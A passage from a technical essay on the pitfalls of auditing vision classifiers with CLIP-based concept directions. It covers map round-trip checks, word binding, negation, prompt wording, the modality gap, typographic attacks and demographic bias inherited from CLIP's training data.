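| Zero-shot CLIP | wings | 0.1076 | 0.1036 | −0.3502 | 0.0632 |
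| Zero-shot CLIP | horns | 0.7588 | 0.5080 | 0.5155 | 0.3196 |
| ResNet-18 | wings | 0.1110 | 0.1837 | −0.2726 | 0.1355 |
| ResNet-18 | horns | 0.7661 | 0.6457 | 0.6101 | 0.4179 |
| VGG19 | wings | 0.0029 | 0.3345 | 0.1870 | 0.3388 |
| VGG19 | horns | 0.9873 | 0.4368 | 0.4347 | 0.2805 |

According to the caption, the images show wings and no horns, but all three networks give horns a strength above 0.75 and wings a strength of about 0.1 or less. Most likely, someone swapped the two names and the images show horned animals. Which concept is present doesn't affect the checks themselves, but it does affect how to interpret them. If the images have no wings, erasing wings should change little, yet for the ResNet-18 it lowers the strength of wings by 0.46, twice as much as erasing horns lowers the strength of horns.

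Take the ResNet-18 and horns for the first check. The strength falls from 0.7661 to 0.6457, so the relative change is

$$\frac{0.7661 - 0.6457}{0.7661} = 0.16 .$$

For wings the ratio is 0.0727/0.1110, or about 0.65. Zero-shot CLIP has 0.04 for wings and 0.33 for horns. Horns lose a third of their strength even though both ends of the map are CLIP models, which suggests that the fitting procedure itself loses information.

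Canizales and colleagues write that all the checks hold, with $\beta$ between 0.037 and 0.65 for zero-shot CLIP and the ResNet-18. But these tolerances are the changes they measured, and any result passes if one sets the tolerance after measuring. A tolerance of 0.65 would allow the ResNet-18's value for horns to fall from 0.77 to 0.27, which is much closer to the CAV's target for images without horns than to its target for images with them.

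Dividing by the original strength also inflates the relative change when the concept is absent, because the original strength is near zero. VGG19's strength for wings rises from 0.0029 to 0.3345, a relative change of 114. The absolute change of 0.33 is easier to interpret because it is about a third of the distance between the CAV's two targets.

The second check has no tolerance, so even a tiny decrease would pass. In all three networks, "erased" horns still keep between 63% and 65% of the strength they had after the plain round trip. Similarly, in a separate comparison of wheels and ears, erasing wheels lowered their strength only from 0.92 to 0.79. Erasure does affect the intended concept more than the other one. In the ResNet-18, erasing horns lowers the strength of horns by 0.23, while erasing wings lowers it by 0.04.

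The values reported for the third check do not match its formula. The formula compares the edited features with the original ones, which gives values between 0.20 and 0.41 for zero-shot CLIP and the ResNet-18. The paper gives a range of 0.0048 to 0.390 for those two networks. Comparing the edited features with the features after the plain round trip gives exactly these limits, but the lower one then comes from VGG19, not from either of those two networks.

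The choice of baseline can make VGG19 look like the best or the worst of the three. When the researchers erase wings, its value for horns changes by 0.56 relative to the original features but by 0.0048 relative to the features after the round trip. The second baseline isolates the effect of an edit better but hides the damage that the maps do before any edit, so an auditor should report both.

None of the checks replaces the others. The ResNet-18 and CLIP both have 512 dimensions, so even a random invertible matrix $m$ would pass the first check perfectly if the return map were its exact inverse. Canizales and colleagues tried the pseudo-inverse as a return map, but it was unstable under editing. When they erased the concept of wheels, its strength rose from 0.93 to 10.6. They therefore trained a separate return map to predict the vision model's features from CLIP's embeddings. This map loses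 more in a round trip without edits but gives reasonable values after an edit.

### VGG19 and the mismatch of dimensions

VGG19 did much worse than the other two networks. After the round trip, the gap between horns and wings fell from 0.98 to 0.10 for VGG19, and from 0.66 to 0.46 for the ResNet-18. VGG19's strengths for horns and wings moved towards each other, as they would if the return map produced something close to the average image whatever its input.

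This makes a quite convincing case that the map, rather than the network's own logic, causes VGG19's implausible explanations, as Canizales and colleagues suggested. (They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro rate each concept as relevant or irrelevant to the class.) A result from one of their erasure methods also supports this. The method first rebuilds the CLIP embedding from a few concepts, and for VGG19 this step often changed the prediction before they had erased anything.

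They attribute the poor mapping to the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 in VGG19's last hidden layer and 512 in CLIP's space. The return map's outputs all lie in a 512-dimensional slice of VGG19's feature space, so the map can't restore variation outside it. Moayeri and colleagues also found that linear maps work worse from a smaller space to a larger one.

If this is right, the return map is the main problem, and ordinary concept scores for VGG19, which use only the forward map, could be better than its explanations suggest. Computing $R^2_t$ for "horns" on the forward map would settle this. The published strengths can't, because every VGG19 value after the first column depends on both maps.

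With many features, the forward map can also overfit. Mangal and colleagues fitted theirs to the roughly 21,000 training images in RIVAL10. With that many images, a map from 4,096 features of pure noise would reach an R² of about 0.2 on the images used to fit it, compared with 0.02 for 512 features. R² therefore has to be measured on held-out images.

Moayeri and colleagues found that fitting the aligner to class labels instead of CLIP's embeddings improved ImageNet-related classification by 8.5 percentage points for two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), but by only 1.5 points for two ResNets. They think the transformers improved more because these models have fewer features than CLIP, which makes it hard to predict all of CLIP's dimensions from their features.

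### Linear and nonlinear maps

Canizales and colleagues mention that a small nonlinear network might map VGG19 better, but they kept their maps linear. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) use a nonlinear map in *CE-FAM*. They pool the features from every layer of the classifier, join them into one vector, and train a multilayer perceptron (a simple nonlinear network) to predict CLIP's image embedding from it. They use all the layers because they suspect that the last one has lost low-level information, such as colour.

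This is a reasonable concern for anyone testing simple visual properties at the last layer, but their results on colour are disappointing. They measured how well the method located concepts in a picture. On a ResNet-50, its hit rate for objects was 0.436, twice that of CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that matches concepts with single channels of the network. For colours, its hit rate was 0.114, against 0.270 for CLIP-Dissect.

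A more flexible map also makes the result harder to interpret. The early layers still contain much of the image's detail, so a powerful enough network could learn to detect horns from their edges by imitating CLIP, even if the classifier never combines those edges into anything like a horn. A high score would then show only that a network can detect horns from the classifier's activations, not that the classifier represents them.

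Shared nonlinear layers also have technical drawbacks. They make the fit for "horns" depend on the fit for CLIP's other dimensions. The concept no longer has a single direction in the vision model's feature space, because the gradient of the score changes from image to image.

A nonlinear map can still help diagnose why a linear map fails. If both use the same last-layer features and the nonlinear map predicts CLIP's "horns" score much better on held-out images, the features contain relevant information that the linear map misses. The linear map's poor predictions are then not good evidence that the vision model lacks the concept. If both maps fail, the cause is probably not that the linear map is too inflexible.

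### Choosing the alignment images

Moayeri and colleagues found that a random fifth of the ImageNet training images, or all the images from about a third of the classes, was enough to reach full accuracy. But they tested maps into another vision model trained on ImageNet, not into CLIP, and they measured class accuracy. Accurately mapping a concept that appears in a few hundred ImageNet photographs could easily require all of those photographs.

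The variety of the images probably matters more than their number. In RIVAL10, horns pass the 70% threshold in only one class, deer. A map fitted to RIVAL10 can therefore predict CLIP's "horns" score quite well from anything that distinguishes deer from the other nine classes, such as long legs or woodland. Wings pass the threshold in both the plane and bird classes, which have little else in common, so the same alignment set is likely to give a better direction for "wings" than for "horns".

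ImageNet has more kinds of horned animal, but most of them are photographed on grass or rock. As in example B, testing the map on held-out photographs from the same source can't reveal whether it relies on the background. Photographs of hornless goats in a meadow and mounted antelope heads on a wall would make a much better test set than another thousand photographs of wild ibexes.

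## When the text does not pick out the concept

A phrase may not mean in CLIP what it means to the auditor, and even a good aligner can't correct that. An error in the concept vector $t$ enters the concept direction $Wt$ of every vision model that she tests with that phrase. If five networks all show the same surprising link between a class and "horns", she may be looking at one error five times. (CLIP's image scores can also go wrong in other ways, for example through writing in the picture or learned associations.)

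### Word order and binding

"Horse eating grass" and "grass eating horse" contain the same three words but describe different scenes. A model that treats a phrase as an unordered collection of words, a "bag of words", gives both the same vector. CLIP comes close to doing this when it compares text with images.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues documented the problem in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). Their benchmark, ARO (for attribution, relation and order), has four tasks in which a model must prefer a picture's correct caption over the same caption with its parts rearranged. Several models did no better than chance.

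Some ARO questions can be answered without seeing the picture. A language model could reject "the grass is eating the horse" because grass doesn't eat horses, and some of the other wrong captions are ungrammatical word shuffles. *SugarCrepe* (2023) used ChatGPT to write more sensible wrong captions, which scored higher for common sense and grammar than the older kind on 86% of examples. A high score on ARO therefore proves rather little, but CLIP is still weak on SugarCrepe. When the wrong caption swaps parts of the correct one, CLIP chooses correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

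That figure comes from *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025). The researchers investigated whether one of CLIP's encoders loses track of which attribute belongs to which object (a link called "binding"), or whether both keep track and the comparison between them fails. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped 50% to 58% of the time. They then trained linear probes on each encoder separately to name the attribute of a given object. The probes reached at least 95% accuracy on images and 99% on text, for pairings that were not in the probes' training data.

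Guessing would have given 12% to 25%, but this baseline is too low because probes also reached 66% for images and 85% for text on encoders that Koishigarina and colleagues trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Their other experiment is more convincing. They froze both encoders and trained a single matrix $A$ to multiply the text embeddings, with swapped captions as the wrong answers. Accuracy on the synthetic scenes rose to between 94% and 97%. A matrix can't add information about the scene, so the embeddings must already have contained it. On photographs, accuracy on ARO rose from 63% to 82% for relations but only from 63% to 69% for attributes.

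Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) offer an explanation in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* A scene's embedding is roughly a sum of vectors for its objects, and each object's vector is mostly a sum of vectors for its concepts. Summing the concept vectors alone accounts for up to 84% of the variance in CLIP's text embeddings and 71% in its image embeddings, and treating each object as a unit adds about 10 percentage points. That small extra part encodes which concepts belong to the same object. Uselis et al. suggest that the two encoders form it differently for each combination of concepts, so the text and image versions don't match for new combinations. The evidence comes mainly from synthetic scenes.

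CLIP's training also does little to reward getting the pairing right. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, analysed a simplified training loss with one wrong caption per image. If that caption is the swapped one in 1 of every 1,000 cases, a scorer that binds perfectly has a lower loss than a bag-of-words scorer by at most about 0.0007, plus a term that is tiny when other captions are easy to reject. For comparison, guessing has a loss of 0.69.

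### Auditing "red car, blue house"

Suppose a vision model has four features that perfectly measure red cars, blue cars, red houses and blue houses. Suppose also that CLIP's vector for a phrase is the sum of its words' vectors, and that each word matches the two relevant features equally, as "red" does with red cars and red houses. The concept direction for "red car, blue house" is then $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, and so is the direction for "blue car, red house". A head that uses only the red-car feature will show the same sensitivity to both phrases, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the vision model doesn't link colours to objects.

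Splitting the caption into phrases and combining their scores, a strategy that *ABE-CLIP* (2025) describes, doesn't avoid this problem in this idealised case. The direction for "red car" is $(2, 1, 1, 0)$. A picture of a red car and a blue house scores 2, and a picture of a blue car and a red house scores $1 + 1 = 2$.

Real vision models may well encode the pairing. Uselis and colleagues rebuilt the scene embeddings of DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, as sums of object vectors. Probes identified the objects with 96% to 98% accuracy. An untrained network reached 90% on one of the datasets, so not all of this accuracy reflects what DINOv2 learned. Still, equal scores for a phrase and its swapped version would be poor evidence that such a model lacks binding.

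Equal scores are the symptom to look for, and the cheapest check needs no images. The auditor embeds the phrase and its swap, scales both vectors to length one, and measures the distance between them. For any image embedding $c(x)$ of length one,

$$|t_1 \cdot c(x) - t_2 \cdot c(x)| \le \|t_1 - t_2\| ,$$

and the same limit applies to cosine scores from aligned features. Lo measured this distance on 675 pairs of captions with two objects and two colours. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the version that Moayeri and colleagues used, the average was 0.24, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.97.

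If the distance is close to zero, the test can't distinguish the two phrases on any image. A larger distance doesn't guarantee that it can, because the vectors may differ in ways unrelated to what the images show. The auditor then needs a few photographs of both arrangements to check whether CLIP itself ranks them correctly. If it doesn't, she could try $At$ in place of $t$, which changes the concept direction to $WAt$. But the gain for attributes in photographs was small, so she should test the new vector on the same photographs before relying on it.

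### Negation

An auditor may also want to test for "a goat without horns". Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, so this phrase may get nearly the same vector as "a goat with horns". They also found that the encoder weights the words in a compound phrase unequally. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) reported a small experiment with a consistent result. They joined pairs of captions and expressed each joined caption's embedding as a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. The first caption had an average weight of 0.59 and the second 0.47, though the weights varied considerably between pairs.

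Recent benchmarks confirm the problem with negation. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), most CLIP models scored at or just above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test, and the best result was 39%. SigLIP and AIMV2, two newer models, did no better. Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of captions in the training data contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) adds that the captions that do often don't match the picture.

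Negation matters for the chest X-ray audit by Nicolson and colleagues because they took their concepts from radiology reports, which routinely list what the radiologist did not find. The performance of BiomedCLIP, their reference model, fell by 15.8% on a chest X-ray test when negation was introduced. BiomedCLIP could therefore place a sentence that rules out a fracture close to one that reports a fracture, and both could rank high for the same class.

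As with binding, CLIP's embeddings may contain some information about negation that the usual comparison doesn't use. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation, and made CLIP respond better to negated text by moving embeddings along it. They also argue that retrieval scores, often used to evaluate fixes for negation, can't reliably show whether a model understands it. An auditor who switches to a reference model fine-tuned on negated captions should therefore still test that model on her own phrases.

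In an audit, the typical symptom is that a phrase and its negation both appear among the top concepts for a class. To check, the auditor can rank the same images by how well they match each phrase. The two rankings should be roughly opposite. If they agree, CLIP has not captured the negation.

Moayeri and colleagues avoided both negation and compound phrases by giving each concept its own vector. To find a dog on a beach at sunset, they scored "dog", "on the beach" and "at sunset" separately and kept images that scored above a threshold, such as three standard deviations above the mean, on all three. To exclude a concept, they required its score to be below a threshold. They illustrated the method with retrieved pictures and did not give error rates.

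A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean suits a search for rare pictures in a large collection, but it can mislead in an audit. In any set of numbers, at most a tenth can be that far above the mean. If the auditor sets the threshold using ibex photographs, nearly all of which show horns, at least 90% of the photographs will fail the test for "horns". The threshold has to come from a broad set of images or from a few labelled examples. Thresholds also don't solve the binding problem, because a picture of a blue car beside a red house passes the tests for both "red" and "car".

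Sensitivity tests need a direction rather than a threshold. To find out whether a class depends on the absence of horns, the auditor can test "horns" and look for a negative sensitivity. Reversing a word's vector is a poor substitute for using its antonym, since Bhalla and colleagues found that antonyms such as "day" and "night" are not opposites in CLIP's space.

### Templates and synonyms

Even a simple concept can be worded in many ways, and each wording gives a different vector. *Modeling Variants of Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP with 1,000 templates that varied in article, synonyms, length, person, tense and sentiment. Even adding or removing "a", or replacing "photo" with "image", affected performance.

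Changing only the prompt template, with the same model, images and class names, can have a very large effect on accuracy. In *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026), a variant of CLIP reached 3.3% accuracy on one dataset with the dataset's usual templates, and 42.1% with a common photo template. On another dataset, the same change raised accuracy only from 40.6% to 47.8%. This variant may be unusually sensitive, but OpenAI's CLIP is also sensitive to wording. *PRSM* (2025) found that CLIP's search results were fairly stable under shallow changes of wording and less stable when the paraphrase altered an important attribute. As that paper points out, some of this instability is legitimate, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

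The standard recipe averages over templates, which makes the concept vector steadier but hides how much the wordings disagree. Let $t_1, \dots, t_n$ be the vectors for $n$ wordings and $g$ the gradient of a class logit. Then

$$g \cdot W \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_i t_i \right) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i g \cdot W t_i ,$$

so the sensitivity to the averaged vector is just the average of the separate sensitivities. Four wordings with sensitivities of 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and −0.10 give an average of 0.20. The single figure suggests a clear positive effect, although one wording has the opposite sign.

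A test result that changes sign or rank with the wording suggests that the text does not pick out the concept. The auditor should repeat the test over several paraphrases, keeping a separate vector for each, and report the range of results along with the average. This takes one extra matrix multiplication. She should vary the concept word as well as the template, because testing "horns", "a horned animal" and "a pair of horns on its head" reveals more about how CLIP represents horns than testing thirty templates around one word. She should leave out "antlers", which names a different thing. She should also choose the paraphrases before seeing any results, or she may drop the ones that don't fit.

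The spread across paraphrases partly replaces the safeguard used by Kim and colleagues, who retrained each CAV many times on fresh random images. But paraphrases aren't independent samples. If CLIP associates every wording of "horns" with rocky slopes, they will all give the same wrong result, and a t-test across them would greatly overstate the certainty. Comparing against random text vectors tests only whether "horns" does better than arbitrary text.

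### The modality gap

The separation between images and texts in CLIP's space is called the modality gap. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) defines it as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, after scaling all embeddings to length one. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports a gap of 0.859 for CLIP and 1.128 for SigLIP2, a newer model. According to *COMET* (2026), the researchers who first described the gap traced it to the random initial weights of the two encoders, which place images and texts in separate cones that persist through training. Others have proposed different causes.

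An aligner with an intercept gives the aligned features the same average as CLIP's image embeddings on the alignment set. A concept test therefore compares vectors from the image region with a vector from the text region. *Hide and Seek* (2026) models each embedding as the average of its region plus a part specific to the item. With $t = \mu_{\text{text}} + u$ for the concept and $\mu_{\text{img}} + v$ for the image, the score is

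$$t \cdot (\mu_{\text{img}} + v) = \mu_{\text{text}} \cdot \mu_{\text{img}} + \mu_{\text{text}} \cdot v + u \cdot \mu_{\text{img}} + u \cdot v .$$

Only the last term compares this concept with this image. The first term is the same for every score. The second, $\mu_{\text{text}} \cdot v$, shifts an image's scores for all concepts by the same amount, and the third, $u \cdot \mu_{\text{img}}$, shifts a concept's scores on all images by the same amount. A concept with a large third term can therefore score highest on many images, regardless of what they show.

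The gap also affects sensitivity, because every concept direction contains the shared part $W\mu_{\text{text}}$, which can make a class appear to respond to every concept. Suppose this part contributes 0.3 to the sensitivity of the ibex class, and the specific parts contribute 0.1 for "horns", −0.1 for "hooves" and −0.2 for "trumpet". The totals are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. All three are positive, so with a linear head each concept gets a TCAV score of 1. The concepts are still in the right order, but their signs are uninformative because the shared part determines them. If nearly every concept has the same sign for a class, including concepts unrelated to it, the auditor should suspect the gap.

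The usual correction is mean-centring, which subtracts averages. Canizales and colleagues adopted it from Bhalla and colleagues, who then rescale the results to length one. In the measurements above, centring reduced CLIP's gap from 0.859 to 0.339.

The corrected values depend on which concepts go into the average. In the ibex example, the three totals average 0.23, so centring gives "horns" a sensitivity of 0.17 (leaving out the rescaling). If the auditor adds "beard" with a total of 0.9, the average rises to 0.40 and the value for "horns" falls to zero, even though neither the vision model nor CLIP has changed.

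A contrast between two concepts avoids this. The direction $W(t_1 - t_2)$ doesn't contain $\mu_{\text{text}}$, so the auditor needn't estimate it. "Horns" minus "trumpet" is 0.3 in the example, with or without "beard" on the list. For image scores, a contrast removes the first two terms of the formula but keeps a constant preference for one of the concepts, $(u_1 - u_2) \cdot \mu_{\text{img}}$. Comparing the contrast between two images $a$ and $b$ removes that as well:

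$$(t_1 - t_2) \cdot (v_a - v_b) = (u_1 - u_2) \cdot (v_a - v_b) .$$

This makes contrasts safer than single scores, if the auditor reports them as contrasts. A positive result for "horns" minus "ears" means the class responds more to horns than to ears, which could be because ears count against the class. The second concept should be just as likely to appear in the pictures and relevant to the question. Contrasts don't help with binding or negation. For example, "red car, blue house" and "blue car, red house" differ only in which color goes with which object, and CLIP matches that badly.

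The easiest way to check for the gap is to run the test with and without centring. Centring does not always improve results. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) found that, with templates written for each dataset, the change in CLIP's classification accuracy ranged from −4.2 points on a set of flower photographs to +4.1 points on satellite images. With a generic template, the gain on the satellite images was 15.3 points. That paper treats centring as a diagnostic rather than a practical improvement, and an auditor can do the same. If a class responds to "horns" only before centring, or only with one particular list of concepts, she shouldn't report the response as a property of the vision model.

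## When CLIP's image scores respond to something else

CLIP can score pictures wrongly even for a well-chosen phrase. A photograph might get a high score for "horns" because the word appears on a sign in the background, or because the animal is an ibex, even if its horns are outside the frame. These scores are the labels of the probe, so the regression formula shows where an error in them goes. Split CLIP's centred scores on the alignment images into a part $s$ that follows the concept and an error $e$. Then

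$$Wt = F^{+}(s + e) = F^{+}s + F^{+}e .$$

The last term is what the error adds to the concept direction. It is zero if the error is uncorrelated with each of the vision model's features across the alignment set. An error can therefore distort an audit only if it occurs on pictures in the alignment set and the vision model's features vary with whatever causes it.

### Writing in the picture

CLIP responds to written words in an image, and a word often affects its classification more than the object beside it. In 2021, Goh and colleagues attached handwritten labels to objects, and CLIP classified the objects as whatever was written on the labels. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), subsequent work traced the effect to specialised attention heads (components that move information between parts of the image) in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image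 Setting* (2025) cites a 2021 explanation that some neurons respond to a concept in any format, so a picture of a thing and its written name have similar effects.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured this sensitivity in 99 vision-language models. They took 1,162 photographs covering 660 object labels. In each photograph, a sticky note next to the object had an unrelated English word handwritten on it. A model passed if its image embedding was closer to the object's name than to the written word. For comparison, they made a second version of the photographs by painting over the writing in the colour of the note, and a third by typing the word back in digitally.

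Handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The drop was much larger for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the reference model in the text-to-concept work. Its accuracy was 97.6% with the writing painted over, 39.7% with handwriting and 20.2% with typed words. Guessing would give 50%, so this model usually matched the image to the written word rather than the object.

Training data made a large difference. The same architecture fell only from 98.4% to 91.8% when trained on pictures from a collection filtered by caption text. The makers of another collection kept only image-text pairs that one of OpenAI's CLIP models scored highly. A model trained on that collection reached 71.2% on the handwritten notes, compared with 88.7% for a model trained on the unfiltered pool. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passed on the OpenAI model's sensitivity to text. A concept probe also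 learns from CLIP's scores, but it can learn only what can be expressed using the vision model's features.

### How far the writing gets

In text-to-concept, CLIP never processes the audited photographs, so writing can distort its scores only in the alignment set. ImageNet contains writing, since its classes include menus, comic books and street signs, and watermarks also appear in classes where writing is less expected. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) reports that 90 of the 1,300 training images for "granny smith", a kind of apple, have a watermark, which is "iStockphoto" in 53 of them.

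The vision model's features must also vary with the writing. A model can detect writing without being able to read it, so this is possible even though most of the vision models that Moayeri and colleagues tested could barely recognise digits. When the researchers who counted watermarks altered pictures to make a classifier more confident of "granny smith", text-like marks kept appearing. *Mark My Words* (2023) describes a similar link between Chinese watermarks and the class "carton", and warns that networks trained on ImageNet can develop watermark detectors.

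With such a detector, the regression can capture only the average effect of writing. Suppose a word raises CLIP's score for a concept by $\delta$ and appears in a share $q$ of the alignment images with writing. If the vision model encodes the presence of writing but not which word it is, the regression gives its writing detector a weight of $q\delta$. The share $q$ must be close to zero for "horns" but could be substantial for "stock photo". Among the "granny smith" images alone, it would be 53/90, or 0.59.

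Writing also often appears with things that a vision model encodes very well. If many cartons in the alignment set have "orange" printed on them, CLIP may score them highly for "orange" even where no fruit is visible. The vision model can't read the word, but it recognises cartons, so the direction for "orange" shifts towards cartons and the carton class appears to respond to oranges.

For most concepts, I would expect this route to do little harm in text-to-concept. Other methods are more exposed:

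- A CLIP-based concept bottleneck model predicts a class from CLIP's concept scores for the picture in front of it. Nothing stands between the writing and the score.
- Huang and colleagues keep CLIP away from the audited images, but their pool of probe images for LG-CAV includes the 500 that CLIP scores highest for the concept. Selecting by CLIP's score gathers the misread pictures together. If 100 pictures in a large collection have the word written on them, they could fill a fifth of those places.
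- Yamauchi and colleagues let a language model propose 100 candidate descriptions for each explanation, and a vision-language model that sees the audited picture proposes another 30. A sign in the picture can therefore put a false candidate on the list, though the final ranking still uses the classifier's features.

The choice of vision-language model matters a lot in TEXTER and similar systems. On the handwritten notes, GPT-4o lost less than 3 points, while a small LLaVA model lost 59. Westerhoff and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-VL, which TEXTER uses.

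### Concepts that CLIP infers from the company they keep

CLIP may raise its score for a part because it recognises the whole, or for an object because it recognises the usual surroundings. A vision model's features rarely prevent this kind of error, because vision models are good at encoding wholes and surroundings.

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's score for a concept depends on the concept being visible. They paired a class that normally has the concept with one that never does. For "paw", they compared CLIP's average score on pictures of lesser pandas with a visible paw, lesser pandas with no paw visible, and black swans. They used nine or ten such combinations in each of three datasets, including MonumAI (photographs of monuments) and CUB (photographs of birds), and drew ten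 random samples for each combination.

| Dataset | Usual class, concept visible | Usual class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate | AUROC within the usual class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 | 0.550 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 | 0.485 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 | 0.495 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which images without the concept had the higher average score. In ImageNet, a visible concept raised the score by 0.17. Belonging to the concept's usual class raised it by 4.36, about 26 times as much, even when the concept wasn't visible.

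CLIP is probably somewhat better than these numbers suggest. Kazmierczak and colleagues point out that the pictures without the concept include many more close-ups, which push scores up. A portrait of a panda's face shows no paw, for example, but the panda fills the frame. The CUB labels came from an automatic detector, and some of the concepts, such as "brown or grayish body", are hard to hide in a photograph of the bird, so "not visible" may often mean that the detector missed the concept. The second class was also usually very different from the first (the ImageNet pairs include tiger cats and gondolas), so the gap between an ibex and a sheep would be smaller than 4.36. Even after a large correction, though, the numbers would still show CLIP responding mainly to the class.

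This changes how we should read the average AUROC of 0.8 that Moayeri and colleagues obtained for attributes in RIVAL10, because they compared images across all ten classes, and a score that depends only on the class can do well on such a test. For example, suppose two classes are the same size, horns are visible in 90% of the pictures in one and 10% in the other, and every picture gets its class's average score. A random picture with horns then outranks a random picture without them 81% of the time and ties with it 18% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.90, although the score is no better than guessing within each class.

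Suppose the vision model has one feature for "is an ibex" and another for "horns are visible", and CLIP's "horns" score weights them as in the ImageNet averages. The concept direction is then $(4.36, 0.17)$. After scaling it to length one, the sensitivity is 0.04 for a head that recognises ibexes only by their visible horns and 0.999 for a head that uses everything about an ibex except its horns. This is a lopsided version of example A, with the class itself in place of grass. In an audit, the ibex class will seem to depend on horns almost regardless of how the classifier works, because the "horns" direction is mostly an ibex direction.

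Surroundings cause the same problem, and classifiers do use them. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected photographs that show something often found with an ImageNet class but not the class object. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet still tended strongly to predict the class. If CLIP's "horns" score rises on rocky slopes and the ibex classifier relies on rocky slopes, the audit will attribute the effect of the slopes to horns.

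Kazmierczak and colleagues offer a partial remedy called CHILI. It splits CLIP's score into contributions from individual attention heads and image patches, and gives more weight to heads whose activity overlaps with the concept's true outline in a set of annotated pictures. CHILI raised the AUROC to 0.587 on MonumAI, 0.596 on ImageNet and 0.533 on CUB. They call this a significantly higher detection capability, but it is still close to chance, so I would not use these scores as labels for a probe. The auditor would also lose the convenience of a general aligner, because the corrected score is no longer a dot product with CLIP's image embedding and each concept would need its own regression.

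### People, traits and occupations

The same problem is more serious when the pictures show people. If CLIP gives women higher scores for "nurse" whatever they are wearing, auditors can report CLIP's association between women and nursing as a property of the vision model.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured such links and traced them to training data. The OpenCLIP project trained several versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs. The researchers detected the people in the collection's images and used a classifier to label about 200 million of them by perceived gender. In a check on 648 images, the classifier never confused men and women, though it sometimes chose a gender where human annotators had said "unclear".

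They took 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions containing it and calculated the share of women among the pictures that showed only women or only men. They then measured the link in CLIP itself. With $A$ a set of pictures of women and $B$ a set of pictures of men, it is

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in A} \cos(t, c(x)) - \operatorname{mean}_{x \in B} \cos(t, c(x))}{\operatorname{std}_{x \in A \cup B} \cos(t, c(x))} .$$

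The share of women in the training pictures predicted $d$ with an R² between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the pictures of people used for $A$ and $B$. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. This is good evidence that CLIP learned many of its links from how often words and people appeared together. OpenAI has not released the training data of its CLIP models, so nobody can repeat the count for them. However, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) includes all nine original OpenAI models in its bias tests.

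Counts in the data don't always show what a model has learned. Girrbach and colleagues found that people they labelled as Middle Eastern were about three times as common in pictures with crime-related captions as in the dataset overall, and people they labelled as Black about one and a half times as common. But their attempt to predict CLIP's racial bias from such counts was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

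Now take a vision model with one feature for a nurse's uniform and another for perceived gender, equal to 1 for women and 0 for men. Nothing in the model connects the two. CLIP's score for "nurse" is

$$\text{uniform} + 0.5 \times \text{woman} ,$$

and the regression recovers the direction $(1, 0.5)$. The auditor scores photographs of women and men in ordinary clothes. The women score 0.5 higher for "nurse", and she reports that the vision model associates women with nursing. A sensitivity test would mislead her too, because any class whose logit rises with the second feature would appear to respond to nurses.

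For dot-product scores, the gap between the two groups is always

$$(Wt) \cdot (\bar f_A - \bar f_B) ,$$

where $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_B$ are the vision model's average features for women and men. The second factor belongs entirely to the vision model. If it is zero, the features block the link and the gap disappears. That is unlikely for a general image classifier, since features for hair and clothing are enough to make the averages differ. The first factor contains CLIP's labels, so a gap proves only that the vision model can tell the groups apart somehow, along a direction that CLIP helped to choose.

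The audit could still be right, because the vision model may have learned the same link from its own data. ImageNet classifiers do learn to rely on things that merely accompany an object, and a model trained on pictures in which most nurses are women could easily treat looking like a woman as evidence of being a nurse. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites research in which bias from a vision model's pretraining affected its later behaviour only if the fine-tuning data was scarce or biased. The model's most recent training data therefore deserves the most attention.

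Three kinds of evidence would help decide whether the link comes from the vision model or from CLIP. First, the auditor can count how often women and uniforms appear together in the vision model's own training set, as Girrbach and colleagues did for CLIP's. ImageNet has no captions to search, so someone would have to label the pictures for both. If the set contains few nurses, or about as many male nurses as female ones, the vision model had little chance to learn the link.

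A more direct approach leaves CLIP out. If the vision model has a relevant class, such as "lab coat", the auditor can show it women and men who aren't wearing one and compare the logits for that class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* uses the same design, but with an accompanying object instead of a person. A difference would show that the model's output for the class is linked to gender. Equal logits would count against a link for that class but wouldn't rule out others.

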